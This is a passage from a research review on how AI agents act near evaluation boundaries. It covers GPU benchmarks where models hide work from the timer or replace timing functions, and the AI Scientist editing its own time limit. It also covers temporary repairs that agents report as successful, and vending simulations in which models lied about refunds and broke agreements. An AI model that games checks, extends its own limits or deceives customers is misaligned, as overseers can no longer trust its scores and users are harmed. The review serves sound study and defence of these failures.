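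The main weakness of the comparison is that the deadlines came as part of the scenarios. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The games with deadlines concerned a race for minerals, a possible first strike, the survival of a government and a military standoff. Those without deadlines concerned alliances and the rise of a rival power. One of the deadline briefings even included an instruction to consider all options, despite the taboo on nuclear weapons, because the alternative was national annihilation.

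Payne argues that each model's style was consistent enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likely cause. Claude escalated about as far with a deadline as without one, which suggests that the deadline briefings did not push every model to new extremes. But Claude had little room to go further, because it typically threatened a strategic nuclear attack even without a deadline.

The models knew that even the "open-ended" games would stop after 40 turns. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents depending on whether there was a deadline. Three of its four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player in such games, while five of its eight games with a deadline were against Gemini.

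The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in nuclear war, but both times a rule that simulates accidents had raised its chosen action to the maximum. The experiment therefore does not show that GPT-5.2 chose to start a nuclear war when time was short. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, on turn four.

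Payne's footnotes mention a game of the minerals scenario that reached turn 40, although the list of scenarios gives it a 15-turn deadline. A planned set of paired games, with the same scenario and only the deadline changed, would be more informative than the overall win rates.

### Hurrying when context seems short

The endings so far were part of a game described in the prompt. A coding agent also faces a limit on its own work, because a long task can fill its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

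In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it appeared to believe that its context was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. The model also consistently underestimated how much room remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", but the name is not evidence that the model feels anxious.

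Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behavior, so the developers added more at the end. They also switched on a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens but capped use at 200,000. With this change, the model worked normally.

This comes close to testing whether the behaviour changes when the boundary moves. The agent could still use only 200,000 tokens, but it had reason to expect a much larger limit. It stopped finishing early, which suggests that the expected limit had caused the behaviour. But the evidence is a company's account of fixing a product. It includes no success rates, and switching to the larger window may have changed other things as well.

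Anthropic, the model's maker, described a different remedy in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5 enough on long tasks, so the developers cleared the context completely and gave a fresh agent structured notes on the work so far. The problem had largely gone with the later Claude Opus 4.5, and they dropped the resets.

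An agent that is about to reach its limit should hurry to save its work and leave a usable result. Hurrying is a mistake when the limit is far away or another session could continue the work, because the agent then gives up quality for no benefit. In the cases that Cognition described, the agent seems to have misjudged where the limit was, and there is no sign that it gained anything by finishing early.

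### Whether training caused these habits

These experiments give good evidence that some models change their behaviour when they learn that an end is near and others don't. They give much less evidence about why. None of them involved training copies of a model on tasks with different endings, which Pardo and colleagues did with simulated robots.

Affonso attributes differences in cooperation mainly to how each company trains its models, since a model's maker predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. But last-round behavior also varied between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by 29 points between rounds nine and ten, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's did not fall. GPT-4.1 nearly stopped cooperating in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano had hardly cooperated before then. The cause of these differences is unclear because the companies may have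 changed the training data, model size and later fine-tuning all at once between versions.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the pressure was extreme. This is plausible, because raters may well prefer diplomatic answers, but Payne notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

Teo comes closest to isolating the effect of one stage of training, because the study compared models of the same size and family with and without instruction training. Only the largest instruction-trained model responded to the stated horizon. Instruction training may have taught the model to cooperate more in lasting relationships, or it may just have made the model better at using information in the prompt, including the stated horizon.

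Models could have learned about last rounds without ever being rewarded for exploiting one. Their training text includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and much of this writing explains why a player should defect at the end. A model that has learned this reasoning can apply it to any game it reads about. If a model defects in round ten of such a game, that is therefore weak evidence about what it would do near the end of its own training episodes, where the points would be real rewards.

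Early finishing by coding agents is closer to that case, because the limit applies to the agent's own run. Training could plausibly cause this habit, since models that received no reward for cut-off answers learned to write shorter ones. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model with different length limits, or different rules for unfinished work, then giving them the same long task. If the copies trained with tighter limits finished early more often, even with plenty of room left, the habit would have come from training.

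## Speed benchmarks in which work escapes the timed interval

Researchers also train and test language models on writing fast programs, many of which run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The score depends on the program's measured running time. The evaluation window is the interval between starting and stopping the clock, which may last only a few thousandths of a second. A program can therefore improve its score by doing some of its work outside that interval.

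### How a benchmark times a program

KernelBench is a widely used set of GPU programming tasks. In each task, a model receives a working program and must write a faster one that gives the same answers. The benchmark starts a clock, runs the new program, stops the clock and checks the answer. The speed-up is the original program's running time divided by the new one's.

Trainers can reward this speed-up directly. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct program 0.3 points plus its speed-up, and each incorrect program nothing. A correct program that ran twice as fast as the original earned 2.3 points.

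Timing a GPU is harder than timing a CPU because the CPU hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result. The GPU keeps this work in queues called streams, which can run at the same time. A benchmark that puts its start and stop markers in one stream times only the work in that stream.

Suppose four programs each do 10 milliseconds of work, and the clock starts at zero:

| Program | When it does the work | Time on the clock |
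|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 to 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Uses a second stream | 0 to 10 ms, in a stream the clock doesn't cover | 1 ms |
| Waits for the check | 3 to 13 ms, after the benchmark asks to see the answer | 1 ms |
| Stores the answer in advance | Before 0 ms | 1 ms |

All four give the right answer, because the benchmark waits for the GPU to finish before comparing results. The last three appear to be ten times as fast as the first, although they do no less work.

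### Work that finished after the clock stopped

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *CUDA-L1* to train a language model to write programs in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, with a reward based on measured speed-up. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) moved work into extra streams that KernelBench's timer did not cover. This produced an apparent 18-fold overall speed-up, which Li and colleagues call entirely artificial.

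The researchers concluded that changing the prompt would not be enough to solve the problem, so they changed the benchmark to wait for all the program's streams to finish before recording the end time. With this correction and several other safeguards, the final model's programs ran 3.12 times as fast as the originals on average, with a median of 1.42.

Users on GitHub found a second exploit (third row of the table). The program returned an object that looked like the answer but held only the inputs. It did the multiplication only when the benchmark compared this object with the correct result, after the clock had stopped. Waiting for all the streams doesn't prevent this, because the program hasn't yet given the GPU any work to finish. Li and colleagues therefore made the benchmark confirm, before stopping the clock, that the output was an ordinary array of numbers stored in memory.

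### Measuring the hidden work

Speed benchmarks give the clearest examples of agents exploiting a boundary, because researchers can measure the true running time by moving the stopping point. They can run the same program on the same inputs, wait until all the work has finished, and compare the two times. In the example above, the second program's time would rise from 1 to 10 milliseconds. Correcting the result for the software company that ended day 500 without customers is harder, because someone would first have to decide what a company in that state is worth.

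Moving work outside the timed interval raised the score, so poor foresight doesn't explain the result. Anyone who uses the program still has to wait for the answer after the clock stops, so the task doesn't really end there and this wasn't a correct strategy for it.

The measurement doesn't show whether the model planned to evade the timing. It may have tried extra streams because they are a normal way to run independent calculations in parallel, and training would then have reinforced them because they reduced the measured time. Li and colleagues introduced several safeguards, so how much of the fall from 18 to 3.12 came from the new clock is also unclear. Training two otherwise identical models, one with each clock, would isolate the clock's effect.

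The results also provide little evidence about harm to people. Here, whoever runs the program experiences a short hidden delay, which a researcher can detect by waiting a few milliseconds longer. A chatbot user's growing dependence may take months to appear and may have causes other than the chatbot. *CUDA-L1* shows that a model can find a gap in a timing method during training and be rewarded for exploiting it. It doesn't show how often training rewards hidden harm to users, or whether a model that learned to exploit a timing gap would also be more likely to harm them.

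### Limiting the reward for a suspicious result

Trainers can also reduce the reward from a timing exploit. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each correct program 1 point plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3. They reasoned that larger gains were uncommon for current models and that a rare timing error shouldn't dominate training.

Suppose an honest program has a speed-up of 1.42 and a dishonest one appears to have a speed-up of 18. Under the *Kevin* formula, the honest program earns 1.72 points and the dishonest one earns 18.3. Under the capped formula, they earn 2.42 and 4. The cap makes the dishonest program's advantage much smaller, but training would still favour that program.

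Liu and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the model's GPU code ran, because some models wrote a GPU program to satisfy the format rules and never used it. Li and colleagues limited extreme rewards too, and had a second model examine any program that caused a sudden jump in reward. They gave this second model the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits.

### Three families of exploits and their defences

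Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark at Nvidia with 235 GPU programming problems taken from 124 AI models. They ran a group of agents on the problems for several rounds, and agents in later rounds could build on earlier valid programs. The benchmark's checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, as reward hacking. Lin and colleagues sort the exploits into three families:

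| Family | How a program appears faster | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | It runs work in a stream or thread that the clock doesn't cover | Forbid extra streams, count threads, and have a language model review the code |
| Stored or delayed results | It reuses an answer from an earlier run, or delays the work until the check | Change the inputs and their memory addresses, repeat the check with random inputs, and accept only finished arrays |
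| Changes to the test environment | It replaces the timing functions, or calculates less precisely than the task requires | Confirm that the timing functions haven't changed, and allow smaller errors |

The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was less precise arithmetic. The program really does run faster, though less accurately, so this doesn't exploit a boundary. The agents also replaced timing functions in 134 submissions, hid work in extra streams in 100 and reused stored answers in 67. These last three exploits account for about half of the flagged submissions.

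In this study, Lin and colleagues had agents search for fast programs but did not train them on the results. The flagged submissions are therefore evidence that agents produce timing exploits when asked for speed. *CUDA-L1* is better evidence that training can reinforce these exploits.

Some exploits could have begun as mistakes. One submission used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it. The first pass calculated the right answer and left it in memory. The recording missed the calculation because part of the program used a different stream, so the timed replays did almost nothing. A human programmer could make the same error, but an agent that keeps the version with the shortest measured time will keep this one.

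The defences have drawbacks. Forbidding extra streams rules out a legitimate programming technique, so submissions may be unable to reproduce the method behind the reference times they are scored against. Lin and colleagues accept this because demanding language-model calculations usually gain little from multiple streams. Lin and colleagues also rely on the standard memory manager of PyTorch, a popular AI programming library, which can put programs written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that need more than half of the GPU's memory. Waiting for every stream, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the technique available, but the benchmark must then identify every stream a program uses.

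### Work done before the clock starts

Preparing answers in advance is harder to judge, because good software often does this. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a case from GSO, a benchmark of software speed, in which GPT-5 built a table of answers when the software library loaded, so the timed part only had to look them up. GSO's detector, which takes a majority vote of several GPT-5 verdicts, classed an average of about 30% of a model's solutions as reward hacks of any kind.

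Suppose a library builds a table when it loads, which takes 2 seconds and saves a hundredth of a second on each use. The table saves time overall after 200 uses, so it helps a server that loads the library once and uses it a million times, but slows down a short script that uses it once. A benchmark that leaves out the loading time would show an improvement in both cases. Starting the clock before the library loads, or timing a realistic mixture of loading and use, would show whether the table was worthwhile.

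Reusing an old answer for new inputs is easier to judge, because the answer should be wrong. In *CUDA-L1*, some programs identified an input by its memory address and returned the stored answer when that address came up again. A few still passed the correctness check because it allowed small errors. Lin and colleagues therefore move the inputs to new addresses before each timed run.

### A time that no program can beat

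A benchmark can also detect hidden work without knowing how the program hid it. Every program has to do some arithmetic and move some data, and the hardware can do each only so fast. Lin and colleagues use this to estimate the shortest possible running time for each problem:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

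A GPU can calculate and move data simultaneously, so its minimum run time is the longer of the times those two tasks take. One of the benchmark problems requires moving about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the GPU's top speed of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum run time. If the measured time is 0.02 milliseconds, either some of the work happened outside the timed interval or the estimate is wrong.

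This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the clock, but it catches only extreme cases. Let $T_k$ be a program's measured time and $T_b$ the time of a reference program. The benchmark's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\min}}{T_b - T_{\min}}}$$

Suppose the physical limit is 50 microseconds and the reference program takes 100. A new program that takes the same time scores 0.5. If it hides 40 microseconds of work from the timer, the measured time falls to 60 microseconds and the score rises to 0.83. That time is still above the limit, so a check against the limit would not flag it.

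The estimate can also cause false alarms, because it uses the sizes of the arrays and ignores the numbers in them. One program in *CUDA-L1* multiplied by a matrix that was zero except on its diagonal, and it ran 64 times as fast as the original by skipping the zeros, which isn't cheating. An estimate that counted the full multiplication could make that speed look impossible. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the program and the estimate.

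### Putting the clock out of reach

Moving the stopping point doesn't help if the program can change the clock, as 134 submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* tried to do. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its clock in a separate process that the program can't alter. It also times the program as part of a complete AI system, where later calculations use its results immediately. A program that returns before it has finished will either delay the next calculation or give it a wrong input, and the benchmark measures both the system's speed and its accuracy.

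Timing a complete system makes a small improvement harder to detect. If a program accounts for 5% of the system's running time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the total. Timing is noisy even for single programs. Li and colleagues found so much variation between runs of identical code that they tested each candidate for 30 minutes.

These exploits are not specific to Nvidia's hardware. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests programs for Ascend AI chips, includes defences against work outside the timed interval, delayed answers and altered timers.

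*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts that METR, which evaluates AI models, has also reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. This small replication used a task in which the model has to speed up a training program. The model could skip the timed training by copying the weights of an already trained model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, caution that METR's examples come from particular tasks and don't show how common such behaviour is among leading models.

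### Extending a time limit

An agent may also try to change how long it can run, as Sakana's AI Scientist did when it edited its two-hour limit. The system's original report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), mentions several such attempts after experiments ran out of time. In another run, the system made its experiment relaunch itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in.

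In *AI Finds A Way*, Sakana's researchers describe these edits as sneaky attempts to gain more time and a better chance of success. Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, offers a simpler explanation. The coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, and removing the time limit is an obvious fix for a timeout error.

Koppel's explanation fits the evidence at least as well. According to the original report, the system had minimal sandboxing, meaning few barriers between the code it wrote and the computer running it. There is also no sign that training had rewarded the system for extending its limits, whereas in *CUDA-L1* the hidden work directly increased the reward. To test Koppel's explanation, researchers could tell the system that the limit is fixed and see whether it still tries to change it. Whatever the cause, the designers could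 prevent the edits by enforcing the limit from a separate program that the system can't modify.

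## Tests of software after the agent's work has been accepted

A careless change to a large piece of software may cause trouble only months later, when someone tries to extend it. Coding tasks for agents usually end long before that. In each training episode in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), for example, a model must fix one reported problem in a software project. It submits its patch, or set of code changes, by printing a fixed phrase, and succeeds only if the patch passes hidden tests. Any trouble the patch causes for later work falls outside the evaluation window.

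Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that a change made for an immediate need creates later. Copying the same code into five files may be faster than writing one shared function, but whoever changes that code next has to edit all five files. If both versions pass the tests at hand-over, they earn the same reward.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 changes that AI assistants had made to public software projects. Automatic code checkers found 484,366 problems that the changes had introduced, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track were still there in the latest version. In one case, GitHub's Copilot used a constant it had never defined, and the error stayed for over three weeks. But 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", signs of poor structure that may never cause trouble. To measure how much such problems hinder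 later work, researchers have to give someone another task on the same code.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did this in October 2026 with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It contains 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each sequence works as follows:

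1. The agent attempts the first task, starting from the developers' code.
2. It attempts the second task twice, once from code that includes the developers' first change and once from code that includes its own.
3. It attempts the third task twice in the same way, once after the developers' two changes and once after its own two.
4. Hidden tests check whether the new task works and whether the results of the earlier tasks still do.

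The model, instructions, limits and tests are the same in both conditions, and the agent starts each task in a fresh session. Only the inherited code differs, so any difference in success is due to the agent's earlier work rather than task difficulty. The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that earlier tests kept passing, except those that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

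Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of later attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations did worse. On the first task, where both sides start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The loss was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests had to pass as well:

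| Code the agent inherited from itself | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes all earlier tests, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

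The 95% interval for the last difference, −0.5 to +6.1, includes zero, so the agents' own code had no measurable disadvantage once it had passed the earlier tests.

### Broken behaviour or awkward code

Pairs in which the inherited code was broken account for more than nine-tenths of the loss on new tasks. This suggests that agents' code is not generally harder to work on, since that should have led to worse results even when nothing was broken.

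One agent had to write a function that reads a list of code changes from a string. Its version dropped the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent found its earlier code, reused the method and failed again. When it started from the developers' version, it used their method and passed.

Part of the 14-point loss comes from the scoring rule, because an agent that inherits a failure can succeed only by repairing something it wasn't asked to repair. The 5.6-point loss better measures how much harder the next task became.

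Much of this broken code would have earned no reward at hand-over either. Agents failed about 57% of the first tasks, and Pan and colleagues carried the results forward anyway. Failing a task lowers the score immediately, so it isn't a way to exploit the boundary. But if whoever accepts the work lacks the tests that would expose the failure, the consequences come later.

A project that reads schedules gives a clearer example of a change that causes failures only in later tasks. The first task was to make the project work with a newer version of Python. The developer defined two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code that relied on the two names, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version. However, the newer code came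 from the project's real history, so it had been written to fit the developer's solution.

The result for working code also has limits. The 647 pairs include only the agents' more successful work. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' changes had a median of 17 lines. Awkward code may matter more in a large project after dozens of changes.

### Code that passes its tests and still causes failures

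Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reached a different result with a similar design. They removed the contents of some functions from a project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests and didn't already solve the next task. The agent then attempted that task on its own version and on the human-written one.

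All the inherited code therefore worked, yet agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from professional software. Agents did better in three combinations, though the largest of these gains was measured on only 16 tasks.

The two studies may disagree less than their main results suggest. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the losses. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. For example, the human version of a function might reject an empty file name while the agent's version accepts it. If no existing test covers that case, both versions pass despite behaving differently, but the next feature may depend on the rejection.

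The studies also used different tasks and models. In Patel and colleagues' study, the average loss was about 4 points on bug fixes and 8 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Pan and colleagues left out pure refactoring. The models in Patel and colleagues' study may also have seen the human versions of these well-known projects during training.

### Longer chains of changes

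Two benchmarks from March 2026 follow agents through more changes, but neither repeats the later tasks starting from code written by developers, so they can't separate the effect of an agent's earlier work from the difficulty of the later tasks.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that start with an empty folder and extend their own program over three to eight stages. In one problem, the program first searches Python files for text, then has to handle other languages, and later has to search by code structure. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose a design that it can extend. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. No model completed every stage of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests from the current and earlier stages at 14.8% of stages. When only the current stage's new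 tests counted, it passed 28.1% of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They count the independent paths through each function, multiply by the square root of its number of lines, and call the result its mass:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with more than 10 paths}}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

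Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines and another with 5 paths and 25 lines. A function's mass is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines, so the masses are 200 and 25. The first function holds 200/225 of the total, which gives an erosion of 0.89. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 public Python projects. It rose over time in 77% of agent runs and 53% of the human projects. These trends are only loosely comparable, because each stage of an agent run adds a feature, while a change to a human project may be a one-line fix.

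Erosion was almost uncorrelated with success at the next stage (−0.02) and weakly correlated with the cost of running that stage (0.17). Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, did not predict when the change would make the next task fail. Agents' code can therefore become messier without making the next agent fail, at least over a few stages.

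Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, used 100 tasks from real projects, each covering an average of 233 days of development. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code. The score for round *i*, $a_i$, is 1 if the code passes as many tests as the developers' final version and −1 if it passes none. The overall score is

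$$\frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i}$$

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count for more, the reverse of ordinary discounting. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The first agent wins by 0.60 to 0.57 when γ is 1, but the second wins by 0.71 to 0.60 when γ is 2.

Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. When models solved a task, their code tended to score worse than the developers' code on a standard maintainability index. But the agents were not allowed to run any tests, and agents that can test their work might break less.

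All these studies of successive tasks found that agents often fail to keep a program working as they change it. Their findings differ on whether working but poorly structured code causes further problems. A larger comparison, planned by Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, may help. Their plan, published in September, is to have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, and then compare the growth of technical debt across releases. They expect it to grow faster with agents but have no results yet. They will add the differences between individual fixes to each project's real history. The agents won't build on their own code, so the study may miss problems that compound.

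### Repairs that don't last

Technical debt can take months to cause problems, but a temporary repair may fail within minutes. Suppose an agent raises the memory limit of a running service and leaves the saved settings unchanged. The service recovers, but the old limit returns at the next restart.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested in October 2026 whether agents' repairs lasted, using 20 tasks, each with one or more faults planted in a simulated business system. Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total, with an hour per attempt to find and repair the faults. After the agent finished, the benchmark kept sending traffic to the system for three minutes. It also restarted the affected service or triggered a fault again, and checked whether the repair had held. In 782 of the 1,948 classified failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't last.

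The failure rate doesn't show whether agents knew their repairs would fail, so the researchers had language models read the records of the attempts and rate how suspicious the agent's conduct was. The most serious category covers strategies meant to pass the checks without doing the intended repair, such as deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting one. Four judges rated 2,272 attempts. Two put none in this category, one put 1.0% there and one put 3.2%. The judges often disagreed, with one calling 15% of attempts at least suspicious and another 68%. Deliberate temporary repairs therefore seem rare, but the ratings are too unreliable to give a precise rate.

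Some of the false reports of success probably occurred because the agents checked their work too briefly. In a separate test, an outside process recreated a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a trial write happened to work between two faults.

A repair that failed after the restart also lowered the agent's score, so the agent gained nothing from the boundary. Models show a similar failure of foresight in business simulations, where they ignore delayed losses that still count against them. Agents might have learned to stop at the first sign of recovery from training tasks that ended there, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

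### What caused the deferred costs

None of these studies trained the same model both with and without later problems counted in its reward. So although they show that coding agents leave problems that appear after hand-over, we can't tell from them whether scoring the work at hand-over taught the agents to do this.

Agents may leave broken code because of limited ability, since an agent that fails the first task will leave broken code however it was trained. They may also leave technical debt because they learned from code written by people, who leave it too.

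The agents' instructions also affect the results of these tests. Chen and colleagues found that models changed fewer lines than developers did, and suggest that models aim for the smallest change that meets the immediate need. But their prompt told the agents to make only necessary changes. The standard prompt in *SlopCodeBench* told agents that they only needed to meet the specification. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid common kinds of poor code, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so the model could write better-structured code than it did with the standard prompt.

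A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one copy's reward also depending on how well later tasks went. If that copy left fewer problems in new projects, that would be evidence that the length of the evaluation window matters.

### Extending the test beyond hand-over

The simplest way to catch broken behaviour is to use cumulative tests, which means rerunning every earlier test after each change. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents do this before finishing a task. These tests would expose the failures behind most of the losses in SWE-Maintain, but the agents there never saw the tests, so it is unclear how many of the failures they could have repaired.

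Cumulative tests can penalise good work when used as a training reward. If an agent breaks something at stage two and never repairs it, every later stage fails, however well the agent does the new work. Trainers could instead assign each failure to the change that caused it.

Follow-on tasks can reveal problems that no existing test covers, as the schedule reader's third task did, but they take many more runs. If agents succeed about half the time, reliably detecting a 5.6-point drop in their success rate takes roughly 1,250 attempts from each starting point. Using the same tasks from both starting points can reduce this number.

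The follow-on tasks should also be hard to predict. In SWE-Maintain, an agent's earlier change was more likely to help with the next task when it had already altered functions that task needed. An agent that could guess the next task might prepare for that task alone. Randomly varying the number of tasks would keep the agent from knowing which one is last.

Restarting the software is a quick, objective way to check whether a repair is only temporary, but it won't reveal every delayed failure. Three minutes of traffic can't expose a fault that takes a week to fill a disk, unless the testers speed up the process or start with a nearly full disk.

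Erosion is a weak predictor of whether the next task will succeed, which is a reason not to reward tidy code instead, even though tidiness takes only seconds to measure. The prompt that more than halved GPT 5.5's erosion also reduced the share of stages the model fully passed from 14.8% to 9.2%.

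## Simulated businesses scored on a closing date

A business simulation usually stops on the day it is scored, so its designers have to assign a terminal value to whatever the agent leaves behind, such as stock, debts and unhappy customers. The accounting rule they choose affects which actions score best in the last week.

### Three ways to close the books

Suppose a food wholesaler starts its last week with $10,000 in cash and stock that cost $4,000, which it can sell for $6,000. The agent running it considers three plans:

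- Carry on: sell the stock and buy another $4,000 of goods for next week.
- Stop buying: sell the stock and order nothing.
- Short a restaurant: carry on, but sell the restaurant's order to walk-in shoppers, who pay $500 more. The restaurant then buys elsewhere for a month, which loses the wholesaler $1,500 in profit.

| Last week | Cash only | Cash plus stock at cost | Cash plus stock, less a reserve for lost customers |
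|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $12,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Stop buying | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Short a restaurant | $12,500 | $16,500 | $15,000 |

If the score counts only cash, the agent gains $4,000 by emptying the shelves. Counting stock as well removes that gain, but shorting the restaurant is still profitable. The reserve turns that profit into a loss. Even with the reserve, an agent that stops buying scores as well as one that keeps buying, although the wholesaler will open next week with nothing to sell.

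Counting stock at cost also fails to penalize overbuying right away. An agent could spend $4,000 on lettuce that nobody will buy, and its score wouldn't change until the lettuce spoiled. A closing write-down, which reduces the value of stock that is unlikely to sell, fixes this.

### How the main simulations keep score

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 has a model run a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the score is the year-end money balance, averaged over five runs. Drinks left in the machine add nothing to the score, so a model should stop ordering in time to sell out. This is correct play under the rules, as a similar strategy was for the software company graded on its cash at day 500.

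Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, count stock as well. Their agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, and its final score is

$$NA_T = B_T + \sum_k c_k h_{k,T}$$

Here $B_T$ is the closing cash, $c_k$ is what one unit of product *k* cost, and $h_{k,T}$ is the number of unexpired units on shelves, in the warehouse or on their way. An agent therefore gains nothing just by running down its stock, but a snack that expires the next day still counts at its full cost. The rule also discourages late restocking visits, which cost 35 yuan per machine per day. A snack is worth the same in the warehouse as on a shelf, so a visit near the end pays only if it brings in enough extra sales before the close to cover its cost. In a continuing business, the same visit could pay for itself over the following week.

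*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) has an agent run up to four online stores for 365 days and scores its total assets at the end of the year. How this scoring affects the last weeks depends on how unsold goods and customer returns made after the year ends count toward the total.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) measures a coffee company's net income over 90 days. At the close, the simulation writes stock down to its recent market price if that is below cost, and writes down debts that insolvent customers can't fully pay. Neither *CoffeeBench* nor *AutoVend* penalizes the agent for the sales it would have made after the close to customers it lost.

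SMB Bench, the produce-buying simulation from Bansal and colleagues, does. It also writes down stock that would spoil before it could sell. Its reserve for lost customers is 30% of the price of the demand lost over the next 28 days. If a restaurant has cut its orders from $200 to $100 a day, for example, the reserve is

$$0.3 \times \$100 \times 28 = \$840$$

If the restaurant would have kept ordering less for a year, the reserve covers only the first four weeks of the loss.

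### Withheld refunds and broken agreements

Vending-Bench is well known for how some models earned their money. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds. In one case, the model offered a customer $3.50 and then reconsidered. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Andon Labs co-founder Petersson says in the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) that the payment was a refund for a faulty item. Petersson warns that a final score can hide such conduct.

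Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, invented bids from suppliers and broke agreements with rival agents. It met those rivals in Arena, a version of the test in which several models compete. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 came second in Arena, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol also broke an agreement when it suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

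These accounts don't show when during the year the refunds were withheld, so they aren't evidence of an end sprint. The broken price agreement isn't evidence of last-round defection either, because the report doesn't place it near the end.

Withholding a refund adds $3.50 to the balance in any month, but a customer who leaves in January can cost the business a year of sales, while one who leaves in late December costs it almost nothing before the close. If models were exploiting the closing date, they should refuse more refunds in the last weeks, and the increase should come later if the simulation runs longer. Andon Labs could start testing this by counting refusals by month.

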